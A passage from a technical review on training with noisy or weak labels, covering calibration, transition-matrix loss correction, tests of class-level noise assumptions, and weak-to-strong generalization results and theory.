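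Agreement across repeated samples adds no information for a simple classifier, because sampling labels from its probabilities only recovers those probabilities. It can help with a language model that reasons before it answers, because the reasoning may differ each time. But larger models do not reliably give a better signal. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) used sampling to measure confidence on questions about medical images, and found that larger models were generally more accurate without a matching improvement in ECE or AUROC.

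Unlike Platt scaling, a separately trained error predictor can change the ranking, because it can use the input or the model's internal activations as well as its confidence. However, it needs examples of known errors, and a thousand gold labels on the film reviews would supply only 106. A related method, *CALIBER* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to train the model itself to state its confidence before and after reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter version had the best or joint-best AUROC on two of four benchmarks, and the 30-billion version was within 0.014 of the best alternative on each of the four. None of these alternatives beat *CALIBER* on both ECE and AUROC. Even so, these results do not show that training greatly improves the ranking of errors.

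### Uncertain inputs and confident errors

Low confidence can reveal ambiguous inputs, but it tends to miss confident shortcut errors, even when the model is well calibrated. A model that answers "entailment" with 89% confidence on every MNLI training pair with complete word overlap is calibrated for that group, but its confidence is the same on the 261 pairs it gets wrong as on the rest. On HANS, where the shortcut is right only half the time, the same confidence would be 39 points too high.

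A model can therefore have a low ECE while relying heavily on shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, fine-tuned five models, including BERT, on eight datasets and counted predictions that relied on words strongly associated with a label. On news topics, these made up 92–97% of predictions, and ECE was only 0.01. On hate speech, the share was similar, at 92–95%, but ECE was 0.36–0.48 because the shortcuts produced more wrong answers. In one example, a model labeled a world news story about US relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business. The researchers count even "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut, and they do not report confidence on shortcut errors separately.

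*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) estimates that such errors make up 9–43% of false answers on questions where the model has the knowledge, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. A calibrated model would also make some confident errors. If the film-review model reported 96% confidence on the easy reviews, where it is right 96% of the time, 36 of its 106 errors (34%) would be made with high confidence. *HACK*'s percentages alone are therefore weak evidence of a special kind of failure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also finds that these errors are consistent across models and datasets, which is stronger evidence because isolated slips would not be consistent.

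*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) comes closer to testing shortcuts, because it added red herrings to problems from a graduate economics exam. The red herrings lowered accuracy most on problems that the models had rated as easy. Part of this is unavoidable, because a red herring can't lower accuracy on problems that a model would have failed anyway. But the models' ratings also predicted their success poorly on all but the very hardest problems.

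The mix of the two kinds of error limits how much a weak model's confidence can reveal. Suppose the hard reviews consist of 60 on which the model is undecided and wrong half the time, and 40 on which a shortcut always misleads it, giving the usual 70 errors. Its AUROC is 0.62 if it is as confident on the 40 as on the easy reviews, and 0.44 if it is more confident on the 40. In both cases, an expert who relabels the 60 reviews on which the model is least confident removes 30 errors and lowers the error rate from 10.6% to 7.6%. All 40 shortcut errors remain, and their share of all errors rises from 38% to 53%.

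## Can class-averaged correction repair weak labels?

Flagging low-confidence labels misses many of a weak model's errors, and gold labels for the whole dataset would make the weak model unnecessary. Another approach keeps the wrong labels and corrects for them on average. If 10.6% of the weak labels in each class are wrong, one can account for that rate when training the strong model, so that it need not learn to reproduce the errors. This requires only a transition matrix (the table of error rates by class), which a few hundred gold labels are enough to estimate usably.

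The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* calls this *loss correction*. The three other ways it lists to adjust training are weighting examples differently, blending each label with the model's own prediction, and learning the adjustment rule itself. Loss correction has the clearest mathematical guarantee of the four, but it depends on the class-level noise model.

### Two ways to use a transition matrix

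Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) describe two corrections in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. *Forward* correction multiplies the strong model's predicted probabilities by the matrix during training. This turns a prediction about the true class into a prediction about the weak label, which can be compared with the actual weak label. Suppose the strong model gives a review a 0.99 probability of being positive. With an error rate of 10.6% in both classes, the probability of a positive weak label is 0.99 × 0.894 + 0.01 × 0.106, or about 0.886. So even when the model is almost certain of the true class, the corrected prediction allows for about one weak label in nine to disagree. After training, one drops the multiplication and uses the model's own probabilities.

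*Backward* correction changes the loss, the penalty for a poor prediction. It multiplies the losses for the possible labels by the inverse of the matrix, so that the average corrected loss on weak labels equals the average ordinary loss on gold labels. Patrini and colleagues prove that this holds if the matrix is correct and has an inverse. For forward correction, they prove only that the model with the lowest corrected loss on weak labels also has the lowest ordinary loss on gold labels. A real network reaches that model only if it is flexible enough and has enough data. Even so, forward correction did better in their experiments.

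They describe class-level noise as an approximation that can still be useful, as with dog breeds so similar that non-experts confuse them whatever the photograph shows.

### Estimating the matrix from gold labels

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimate the matrix from a small gold set. They first train a network on the unreliable labels, then run it on the gold examples and average its predictions within each true class:

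$$\hat{T}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x \in A_i} \hat{p}(\tilde{y} = j \mid x),$$

where $A_i$ is the set of gold examples of class $i$. They call the method Gold Loss Correction. It then trains a new network with forward correction on the unreliable labels and with no correction on the gold ones. (Dawid and Skene's method estimates a similar table for each annotator without gold labels.) Someone who has the weak labels for the gold examples can also simply count how many in each class are wrong.

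Averaging the network's predictions gives the correct matrix of class averages only if, given the input, the unreliable label doesn't depend on the true class. A weak model's labels meet this condition exactly, because the model produces them from the input alone. But using the matrix to correct training requires that, given the true class, the label doesn't depend on the input. Correcting weak labels this way can therefore fail even when the class averages are estimated correctly.

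Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions, because they drew artificial errors from a transition matrix. One test used short film reviews, with gold labels for 5% of the training data, or about 390 reviews. They averaged the error rates over eleven noise strengths. For noise that replaced every label with a random one at full strength, the average error rate was 27.5% without correction and 24.2% with it. For noise that reversed every label at full strength, the averages were 50.2% and 24.9%. Training on the gold labels alone gave an error rate of 45.4%.

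### Applying the formula to the thousand reviews

Let $p$ be the probability that a review is positive, $q$ the probability that its weak label is positive, and $\rho$ the error rate, which is the same in both classes. A positive weak label is either a correct label on a positive review or a wrong one on a negative review, so

$$q = (1-\rho)p + \rho(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{q-\rho}{1-2\rho}.$$

The class-wide rate for the thousand reviews is $\rho = 0.106$. Suppose a strong model learns exactly how often the weak model calls each kind of review positive. Correcting these probabilities gives:

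| Reviews | Share of positive weak labels, $q$ | After correction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, easy | 0.96 | 1.08, clipped to 1 | 1 |
| Positive, hard | 0.30 | 0.246 | 1 |
| Negative, easy | 0.04 | −0.08, clipped to 0 | 0 |
| Negative, hard | 0.70 | 0.754 | 0 |

The correction overshoots on the easy reviews, because it assumes more errors than the weak model made there. Clipping hides this, and the result is correct. On the hard reviews, the correction treats weak labels that are mostly wrong as mostly right. It therefore makes the strong model more confident in the wrong class than the weak labels alone would. (A strong model that does not fit the weak model's errors may do better than these figures suggest.)

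Before clipping, the correction is wrong for every positive review, but the errors cancel out across the class. Nine tenths of the reviews get 1.084 and one tenth get 0.246, which average to the correct value of 1.

Patrini and colleagues can also estimate the matrix without gold labels. They assume that each class has some "perfect" examples, whose class is certain, and look for them among the network's most confident predictions for that class. The predicted label probabilities for such an input then give the class's error rates. Among the thousand reviews, the most confident predictions would be on easy ones, so the estimated rate would be about 4% instead of 10.6%. A correction with $\rho = 0.04$ gives exactly 1 for easy positive reviews and 0.283 for hard ones. Although this estimate is far below the true class average, correcting with it would do slightly less harm on the hard reviews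 than correcting with the true average.

### Which class comes out on top

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula for $p$ gives

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{q - \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 - 2\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is below one half, the denominator is positive, so $p$ is above one half exactly when $q$ is. Symmetric correction can make a prediction more confident but never changes the predicted class. The strong model in the table gets all 100 hard reviews wrong both before and after correction.

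If the error rates differ between the classes, correction can change some predictions. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a positive review gets a negative label, and $\beta$ the chance that a negative review gets a positive one. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, give the general relation, which in the notation used here is

$$q = (1-\alpha-\beta)p + \beta.$$

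If $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, then $p$ exceeds one half when $q$ exceeds $(1-\alpha+\beta)/2$. With $\alpha = 0.20$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.425, and any review with a $q$ between these values changes from negative to positive. But the same threshold applies to every review, and it would have to be below 0.30 to classify the hard positive reviews correctly. The hard negative reviews, at 0.70, would then still be classified as positive. No single threshold can classify both groups correctly, because the weak model calls hard negative reviews positive more often than hard positive ones.

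With more classes there is more than one threshold, but the correction still uses only the predicted weak-label probabilities. It therefore treats two inputs with the same probabilities alike, even if their true classes differ.

The algebra also explains why Hendrycks and colleagues gained so much more from correcting reversed labels than random ones. When more than half the labels are reversed, $1 - 2\rho$ is negative, and the correction flips every prediction. In a two-class task, replacing labels at random makes at most half of them wrong, so a perfectly trained network would predict the same classes with or without correction. The smaller gain of 3.3 points on random labels must therefore have another source. Patrini and colleagues note that a flexible network would not, in principle, need correction for this kind of noise, but that correction can help when data are limited. Gold Loss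 Correction also trains directly on the gold examples. Hendrycks and colleagues say this lets it handle some input-dependent error, but they attribute most of its gains to the matrix.

### What the corrected loss rewards

Backward correction has the same problem. For two classes with equal error rates, the corrected loss when the weak label is $\tilde{y}$ is

$$\ell_{\text{corr}}(\tilde{y}) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(\tilde{y}) - \rho\,\ell(\text{other label})}{1-2\rho}.$$

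At an input $x$, let $\eta(x)$ be the actual chance that the weak label is wrong, $L_R$ the ordinary loss for the right label and $L_W$ the ordinary loss for the wrong one. The weak label is right with probability $1-\eta(x)$, so the average corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\eta(x))\left[(1-\rho)L_R - \rho L_W\right] + \eta(x)\left[(1-\rho)L_W - \rho L_R\right]}{1-2\rho}.$$

Collecting terms and subtracting $L_R$, the loss that a gold label would give, leaves the bias:

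$$\text{bias}(x) = \frac{\eta(x)-\rho}{1-2\rho}\,(L_W - L_R).$$

The bias is zero when an input's own error rate equals the class average. On a hard review it is $0.754(L_W - L_R)$, so the corrected loss averages $0.246L_R + 0.754L_W$, compared with $0.30L_R + 0.70L_W$ without correction. Correction therefore increases the weight on the wrong label's loss from 2.3 times to about three times the weight on the right label's loss.

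On an easy review the bias has the opposite sign, and the corrected loss is $1.084L_R - 0.084L_W$. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, grows without limit for a label as the model's probability for it approaches zero. The strong model can therefore push its corrected loss below any value by becoming ever more certain of the right label. This doesn't hurt accuracy on easy reviews, but it is likely to ruin calibration. Patrini and colleagues point out that the loss can be negative on individual examples even when the assumption holds.

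### Class proportions and accuracy

A class-averaged matrix is still useful for estimating what share of a dataset belongs to each class. The share of positive weak labels, $Q$, depends on the share of positive reviews, $\pi$, and the two average error rates:

$$Q = (1-\alpha)\pi + \beta(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{Q-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

This is true however unevenly the errors fall within each class. If 10% of the reviews in each class of a new batch are again hard, and the weak model labels 57.9% of the batch positive, the formula gives (0.579 − 0.106) / 0.788, or 60%, which is the true share of positive reviews.

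The same matrix no longer corrects accurately if the mix of easy and hard reviews changes. If 20% of the new reviews were hard, the real error rate would be 17.2%, and the weak model would call 56.6% of the reviews positive when 60% are. Correcting that figure with the old error rate would give 58.3%. It is also better to correct the total than to add up corrected and clipped probabilities for individual reviews. If 80% of the reviews were positive, the clipped probabilities in the table above would average 75%.

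A similar formula can overestimate a strong model's accuracy from its agreement with the weak labels, because it counts the errors that the two models share as correct answers. In the running example, the strong model trained on gold labels agrees with 90.2% of the weak labels. If its errors were independent of the weak model's within each class, its accuracy would be (0.902 − 0.106) / 0.788, or 101%. Its real accuracy is 95.1%.

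### Tests of the assumption on real labels

The class-level assumption, that errors depend only on the true class, is almost always strictly false for labels from a weak model. A classifier gives the same label each time it sees an input, so a copy of the weak model could predict every weak label, including the wrong ones. If the assumption held, nothing about the inputs could help predict which labels within a class were wrong.

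Chen and colleagues based their test on this idea. Under the class-level assumption, the lowest possible error rate in predicting noisy labels comes from always predicting the most common label for the input's true class. For the thousand reviews, that rate is 10.6%. A model that had learned to predict the incorrect class on the hard reviews would be wrong on only 4% of the easy labels and 30% of the hard ones, or 6.6% overall. An error rate below 10.6% would therefore show that the assumption is violated.

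They applied the test to Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes in 14 classes with unreliable labels. Using a subset with corrected labels, they calculated that a model would mispredict at least 38.2% of the noisy labels if the class-level assumption held. A ResNet-50 trained on half a million photographs mispredicted only 16.1% of the noisy labels on the rest. They calculated that the probability of this result under the assumption was below $10^{-21250}$. That calculation treats the estimated matrix as exact, so the figure should not be taken literally, but a gap of 22 percentage points is far too large for sampling error to explain.

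In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 (three workers per image) and CIFAR-100 (one worker per image). They then used a trained network to group each class into five clusters of similar images, and measured how often the workers chose each label in each cluster. For comparison, they drew artificial labels from the human transition matrix, so that the errors depended only on the class.

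The human labels differed from the artificial ones on both datasets, with p-values of $1.8 \times 10^{-36}$ for CIFAR-10 and $5.2 \times 10^{-16}$ for CIFAR-100. These are probably too small, because the researchers repeated the measurement ten times using altered copies of the same images with the same human labels, so the repeats were not independent. Still, nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all but automobiles, showed a significant difference on their own.

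On CIFAR-100, about 50 classes showed significant differences between clusters and about 50 did not. Wei and colleagues conclude that, in some classes, human errors may depend on the class alone. That is possible, but each class has only 500 images, or about 100 per cluster, and 40% of the labels are wrong. The standard error of a cluster's error rate is then about 5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss moderate differences between clusters. It could also miss differences within a cluster, since images with similar network features are not always equally hard for people to label.

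CIFAR-10 has three worker labels per image, which we can use to estimate roughly how uneven the errors are. About 18% of the labels were wrong. If every image had been equally likely to be mislabeled and the workers had erred independently, all three would have been right on 56% of images. They were all right on 60%, and some of that difference comes from whole classes being easier than others. For three annotators with the running example's error rates, the corresponding figures would be 71% and 80%. The errors on CIFAR-10 therefore certainly depart from the class-level model, but the departure looks milder than in the running example.

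### How much accuracy the correction recovers

This milder departure still clearly affects training. Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on the human labels and on artificial labels that had the same matrix, each with and without forward correction. They also combined the three workers' labels for each CIFAR-10 image into a majority label and a "worst" label, which is wrong if any worker was wrong.

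| Labels | Wrong labels | Human, no correction | Human, forward correction | Artificial, no correction | Artificial, forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority | 9.0% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, first worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 86.9% | 91.0% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 79.8% | 86.7% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 55.5% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 56.9% |

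With correct labels and no correction, the network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. Errors in the human majority labels lowered its accuracy by about 5 points, while the same number of artificial errors with the same transition matrix lowered it by less than 1. Since the matrix is the same for both sets of labels, this difference directly measures the effect of what the matrix omits, which is which images within each class are mislabeled.

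Forward correction recovered between 7% and 24% of the accuracy lost to the human errors in the table. On the second worker's labels, it did slightly worse than no correction. Some of the shortfall may come from a poorly estimated matrix, which Patrini and colleagues found to be the main obstacle in their experiments. However, the correction did not help more with the artificial labels, where its assumption was true. It added less than 1 point there, because the network had lost little accuracy to those errors on CIFAR-10 and because correcting evenly spread errors seldom changes which class scores highest.

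On CIFAR-100, human and artificial errors did almost equal damage, probably because its hundred classes are narrow enough that a matrix with a hundred rows captures much of what makes one image harder to label than another. Patrini and colleagues had this situation in mind when they discussed dog breeds.

Methods that evaluate examples individually did better with the human labels. *Co-teaching* trains two networks, each of which selects the lowest-loss examples for the other to learn from. It beat forward correction by 3 to 4 points in all four rows. But as Chen and colleagues point out, when errors depend on the input, even a perfect selection of the correctly labeled examples no longer represents the original data. Removing the 106 wrongly labeled reviews from the thousand would reduce the share of hard reviews from 10% to 3.4%. If a shortcut made the weak model mislabel every review of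 some kind, no reviews of that kind would be left.

### Labels made by models

The evidence from people may not apply to weak models, and few studies directly compare model-made errors with class-level ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, had GPT-4o-mini label ten collections of linked items, such as books and web pages. For each collection, they also created two artificial sets of labels with the same number of errors. *Uniform* errors are spread evenly over the other classes, and *pairwise* errors always go to the next class on the list. They then trained GraphSAGE, a network that classifies an item from its own features and those of the items linked to it. The table shows its accuracy on five of the larger collections.

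| Collection | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Uniform errors | Pairwise errors | GPT-4o-mini's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 30.6% | 87.0% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| WikiCS | 30.9% | 78.4% | 70.0% | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| Product-s | 30.3% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 65.5% |
| History | 32.2% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| Photo | 35.6% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 66.1% | 59.3% |

GPT-4o-mini's errors did more damage than uniform errors on nine of the ten collections, and more than pairwise errors did on seven. When the researchers generated each kind of error ten times, GPT-4o-mini kept mislabeling the same items, while uniform errors fell on different items each time.

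This is weaker evidence against the class-level model than the CIFAR image experiment, because the three kinds of error have different transition matrices. GPT-4o-mini's wrong labels tended to fall in a few classes, and the researchers found that such lopsided matrices are associated with lower accuracy. A matrix can represent that part of the loss in accuracy. Some of the errors are also debatable. In the researchers' example, GPT-4o-mini labeled *Islam: A Concise Introduction* "Middle East" when the gold label was "World".

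Islam and colleagues measure directly how far model-made labels depart from the class-level assumption. They have four image classifiers label distorted CIFAR-10 photographs and average their predictions for each one. Their score, *noise transition heterogeneity*, compares each photograph's label probabilities $\bar{p}_i$ with the average for its true class $\bar{p}_{y_i}$:

$$\mathrm{nth} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \bar{p}_i - \bar{p}_{y_i}\rVert_2^2.$$

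The score is 0 if and only if the classifiers give every photograph in a class the same label probabilities on average, so a positive score was almost inevitable. Islam and colleagues nevertheless take the positive scores in all 45 combinations of distortion and strength as proof of input-dependent error.

The size of the score is more informative. It is 0.078 for the thousand reviews, where 10.6% of the labels are wrong. Islam and colleagues report 0.070 for light frost (10.1% wrong) and 0.081 for light pixelation (11.7% wrong). An older benchmark, in which imperfect classifiers label undistorted photographs, scores 0.088 with 10.8% wrong. The comparison is only approximate, because the image scores cover ten classes instead of two and partly reflect how confident the classifiers are. But it suggests that error rates in model-made labels can vary within a class about as much as they do in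 the running example.

### A check with 200 gold labels

Someone with 200 randomly chosen gold labels can test whether one matrix is good enough for a particular weak model, but the test must do more than compare the classes' error rates. The test that Poyiadzi and colleagues propose makes only that comparison, so it would detect no problem in the thousand reviews, where both classes have an error rate of 10.6%.

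The check starts by dividing the sample into hard and easy inputs, using an annotator's judgement or difficulty scores from other models, without looking at the weak model's errors. A typical sample from the running example would give these results:

| Part of the sample | Gold labels | Wrong weak labels | Error rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.10 |
| Easy | 180 | 7 | 4% | 0.01 |
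| One class | 100 | 10 or 11 | About 10.5% | 0.03 |

The next step is to compare hard and easy inputs within each class, because a per-class matrix can describe a gap between classes, as it did for the difficult news topic. In the sample, each class has about 10 hard reviews with 7 errors and 90 easy reviews with 3 or 4 errors. The 66-point gap in error rate within a class has a standard error of about 15 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

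Real difficulty scores will misplace some inputs. If only half of the 20 reviews marked as hard were actually hard, their error rate would be about 37%, compared with 8% for the rest. Within one class, that gap would be less than two standard errors, so it could go undetected in a sample of 200. A small gap in a small sample is therefore weak support for using one matrix.

Drawing 100 gold labels from the hard reviews and 100 from the easy ones reduces the standard error of the hard rate from 0.10 to 0.05. Weighting the groups by their real sizes still gives the rate for a whole class, and the standard error of that rate also falls, from 0.031 to 0.026, because the easy reviews vary so little.

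If the rates differ greatly, one can use a separate matrix for each group. For the easy reviews, $\rho = 0.04$ turns 0.96 into 1. For the hard ones, $\rho = 0.70$ turns 0.30 into (0.30 − 0.70) / (1 − 1.40), which is also 1. This correction reverses the predictions on the hard reviews, which a class-wide matrix could not do. But it requires a reliable way to recognise hard reviews throughout the training data, and a rate clearly different from one half. As the rate approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero and the weak labels become less informative about the class. With 20 gold labels for hard reviews, the estimate of 70% is only two standard errors from one half, so relabelling the hard reviews would be safer than using the formula.

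## What a strong model learns from concentrated errors

Correcting for average error rates seldom changes which class the weak labels favour on a hard input. But a strong model trained on those labels can still give the right answer where they are wrong. Whether it does depends on which labels are wrong as well as on how many.

### Performance gap recovered

Researchers usually measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR). As a formula, it is

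$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{gold-trained model's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}.$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is negative if the student is worse than its supervisor. In one test by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet supervised two stronger networks on ImageNet, where its own accuracy was 56.6%. The first student reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% for the same network trained on gold labels, giving a PGR of 0.58. The second reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on gold labels, giving a PGR of 0.42. The second student was more accurate but had a lower PGR because it had a larger gap to close.

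On 22 language tasks, students typically recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered close to none of it. When predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%.

A single PGR can hide concentrated errors. Suppose a student does as well as the gold-trained model on the easy film reviews (9 errors in 900) but copies the weak model on the hard ones (70 errors in 100). It makes 79 errors, compared with 106 for the weak model and 49 for the gold-trained one, so its PGR is 27/57, or 0.47. That looks like a typical result for a large student, but computing PGR separately for the two groups would show that the student closed the whole gap on easy reviews and none of it on hard ones.

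### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested whether the kind of error matters when the number of errors stays the same. They first trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of SciQ, a set of science questions. The weak supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so that the student could copy its supervisor exactly. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor.

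The researchers then replaced the weak labels with gold labels, randomly flipped until they were only as accurate as the weak ones. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels, because random errors follow no rule and largely cancel out. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a weak classifier with 300 features. The student was then about as accurate as the weak classifier had been before the flips, because it averaged out the added noise but not the classifier's own mistakes.

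They also fine-tuned students on several language tasks with six sets of labels. Each set had the same error rate as a real weak model, but the errors fell on different inputs.

| Inputs with wrong labels | What the student must do to reproduce the errors |
|---|---|
| Those a real weak model gets wrong | Predict where a smaller model fails |
| Random inputs | Memorise each wrong label |
| The longest prompts | Reverse its answer when a prompt is long |
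| The shortest prompts | Reverse its answer when a prompt is short |
| Those the gold-trained strong model is least sure of | Reverse its answer where it has little evidence either way |
| Those the gold-trained strong model gets right most confidently | Reverse its clearest answers |

Recovery varied greatly between these sets, even though they contained the same number of errors. Students recovered well from random errors, and often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's labels, students often improved at first and later learned its errors. They learned the errors much sooner when these were on the longest prompts. All the errors in that set fall on an easily recognised group, so concentration can make errors easier to copy.

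However, the placements differ in how much the errors reduce accuracy, as well as in how easily a student can copy them. A wrong label reduces accuracy less on an input that the strong model would probably get wrong anyway than on one it would get right.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of copying. Burns and colleagues kept the real weak model's labels but added a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak label and asked what the student thought. The same inputs were mislabeled as before, but the student could now reproduce the weak labels by reading them in the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With a training method designed to discourage copying, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though a few tasks still showed real gains.

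The experiment is artificial, since no supervisor writes every label into the input. But Burns and colleagues consider it relevant to future supervision because a very capable model may predict human mistakes well, even though today's models are poor at predicting a smaller model's mistakes.

### Do larger students copy fewer errors?

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with their weak supervisor on the inputs it got wrong. This happened even though larger students have more capacity to learn those errors, and the researchers had trained them to imitate the supervisor without stopping early. They suggest that another model's errors are hard for pretrained models to fit when fine-tuning data are limited.

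Part of this trend would appear without any copying. A larger model makes fewer mistakes of its own, so it has fewer to share with the weak model. Their other measure of copying, that students agreed with the weak model more often than it was right, has the same problem. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, strong models trained only on gold labels agreed with the weak models on about 87% of examples, although the weak models were right on only 79%. A measure of copying should therefore compare the student's agreement on weak errors with that of a gold-trained model of the same size.

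Changes during training are better evidence because they occur within a single student. In the reward task, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before completing one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point, which requires gold labels to identify, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over training to the end and by 10 points over choosing the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels.

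Burns and colleagues reduced copying with a *confidence loss*, which moves each training target towards the student's own prediction. Suppose the weak model gives a review a 0.1 probability of being positive, while the student leans towards positive, which counts as 1. With equal weights, the new target is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, so the student no longer has to reverse its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer errors. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. It can also reinforce the student's own mistakes.

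### Inputs with both easy and hard cues

A student can surpass its supervisor on hard inputs only if it learns something the supervisor does not know. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, trace this to inputs that contain both an easy cue and a hard one. The weak supervisor can use only the easy cue, but it can still label these inputs correctly, and the student can learn the hard cue from those labels. The student can then use the hard cue on inputs that have no easy one.

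For example, a weak model labels "Wonderful, and I laughed the whole way through" as positive because of the first word. A strong model trained on such labels can learn that laughing the whole way through signals a positive review. This should help it with a review that calls the plot thin and the jokes old but ends with the same phrase.

How well this works depends on the number of such overlapping inputs. Suppose 100 positive reviews contain a hard cue but no easy one, and the weak model labels 30% of them correctly. Another 200 positive reviews contain both cues, and it labels 96% of those correctly. Then 222 of the 300 reviews with the hard cue (74%) are labeled positive, so the student should learn the cue correctly. If only 20 reviews contained both cues, the share would be 41% and the student would learn the reverse. The share reaches 50% at about 43 overlapping reviews.

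This calculation assumes that the student gives the hard cue a single meaning. The student could instead learn that the cue means "positive" when it appears with an easy cue and "negative" otherwise, which would match the weak labels more closely.

Shin and colleagues prove a bound on the student's error for inputs with only hard cues. The bound improves when mislabeled inputs of this kind have enough correctly labeled neighbours that contain both kinds of cue. The paper also gives a way to find these overlapping inputs. It first marks inputs on which the weak model has low confidence as having only hard cues, then counts the remaining inputs most similar to them as overlapping. The method can also estimate which of several data sources contains the most overlap, so that one can collect more data from it. Shin and colleagues report that weak-to-strong gains increased with the amount of overlap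 in their experiments.

The first step depends on the weak model having low confidence when easy cues are absent. In the review with the thin plot and old jokes, easy cues are present but misleading. A weak model could be confidently wrong about it, and the method would then treat its label as reliable.

### A proof for small networks and a warning about overtraining

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied the same mechanism in models trained by gradient descent. Their weak model is a linear convolutional network, and their student has two layers with a nonlinearity between them. Each artificial image consists of two patches with cues and one patch of random noise. A hard cue can appear either as a pattern or as its negative, so its effects cancel out in a linear model. The weak model therefore does no better than chance on images with only hard cues, whereas the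 student could in principle classify every image correctly.

What the student learns depends on how much data the weak model labels. With little data, the student fits every weak label, including the wrong ones, partly by memorising the noise patches. Its error on new images can still be close to zero if it has seen enough images with both kinds of cue. Below a certain amount of data, its error stays above 12% of the share of images with only hard cues.

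Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, the student at some early point in training predicts the true class of every training image, even when the weak label is wrong. In their simulation, the weak model was 85.1% accurate, and a student with 20,000 weakly labeled images became almost perfect, then lost accuracy as it began to fit the wrong labels. In their experiments, the student often ended up no better than the weak model, and sometimes worse. They observed this decline but did not prove that it must occur.

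Another experiment used modified images of handwritten digits, some dimmed to 2% of their brightness to serve as hard cues. The student's average accuracy was 84.6% with 500 images, 88.5% with 1,500 and 86.6% with 2,500, while the weak model's was about 86%. The rise and fall match the theory, but results varied by several points between the five runs, so the fall could be due to chance.

The proof covers a relatively harmless form of concentration. Nearly all the weak model's errors fall on images with only hard cues, but the model guesses on those images, so about half of their labels are right. The proof also requires images with both easy and hard cues to be considerably more common than images with only hard ones. If a weak model were wrong on 70% of a group, or on all of it because of a shortcut, the correct labels outside the group would have to outweigh a consistent wrong signal.

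### Which errors the student inherits

Supervisors with equally large errors can produce students with different errors, as Li and Cai showed. They give an exact formula for a linear student that fits as much of the weak labels as it can represent. Let $E_{\text{in}}$ be the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student can represent, $E_{\text{out}}$ the rest, and $A$ the error of the same student trained on gold labels. Then

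$$\text{supervisor's error} = E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + E_{\text{in}}.$$

Unlabeled data cannot show how large each part is. In one example, the supervisor's labels and the student trained on them are identical in two possible worlds, and only the unknown true values differ. In the first world, the student's error is 4.25 and the supervisor's is 3.25, so the student is less accurate than its supervisor. In the second, the student's error is 8.25 and the supervisor's is 11.25, so the student is more accurate.

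Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with fewer of the weak model's errors, although the formula seems to imply that they would inherit more because they can represent more. But the formula describes a student with unlimited data that always fits whatever it can represent. A large pretrained network that trains briefly may be able to represent an error without learning it, especially if the correct rule is easier for it to learn.

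Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive bounds that do not require a linear student. They prove that the student's error can differ from the weak model's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two. The student therefore has to disagree with the weak model to surpass it by much, although training on weak labels is meant to minimise that disagreement. The bound does not identify which labels the student should depart from.

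A similar bound applies to the expected calibration error (ECE). With two classes, it is

$$\lvert \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{weak}} \rvert \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}},$$

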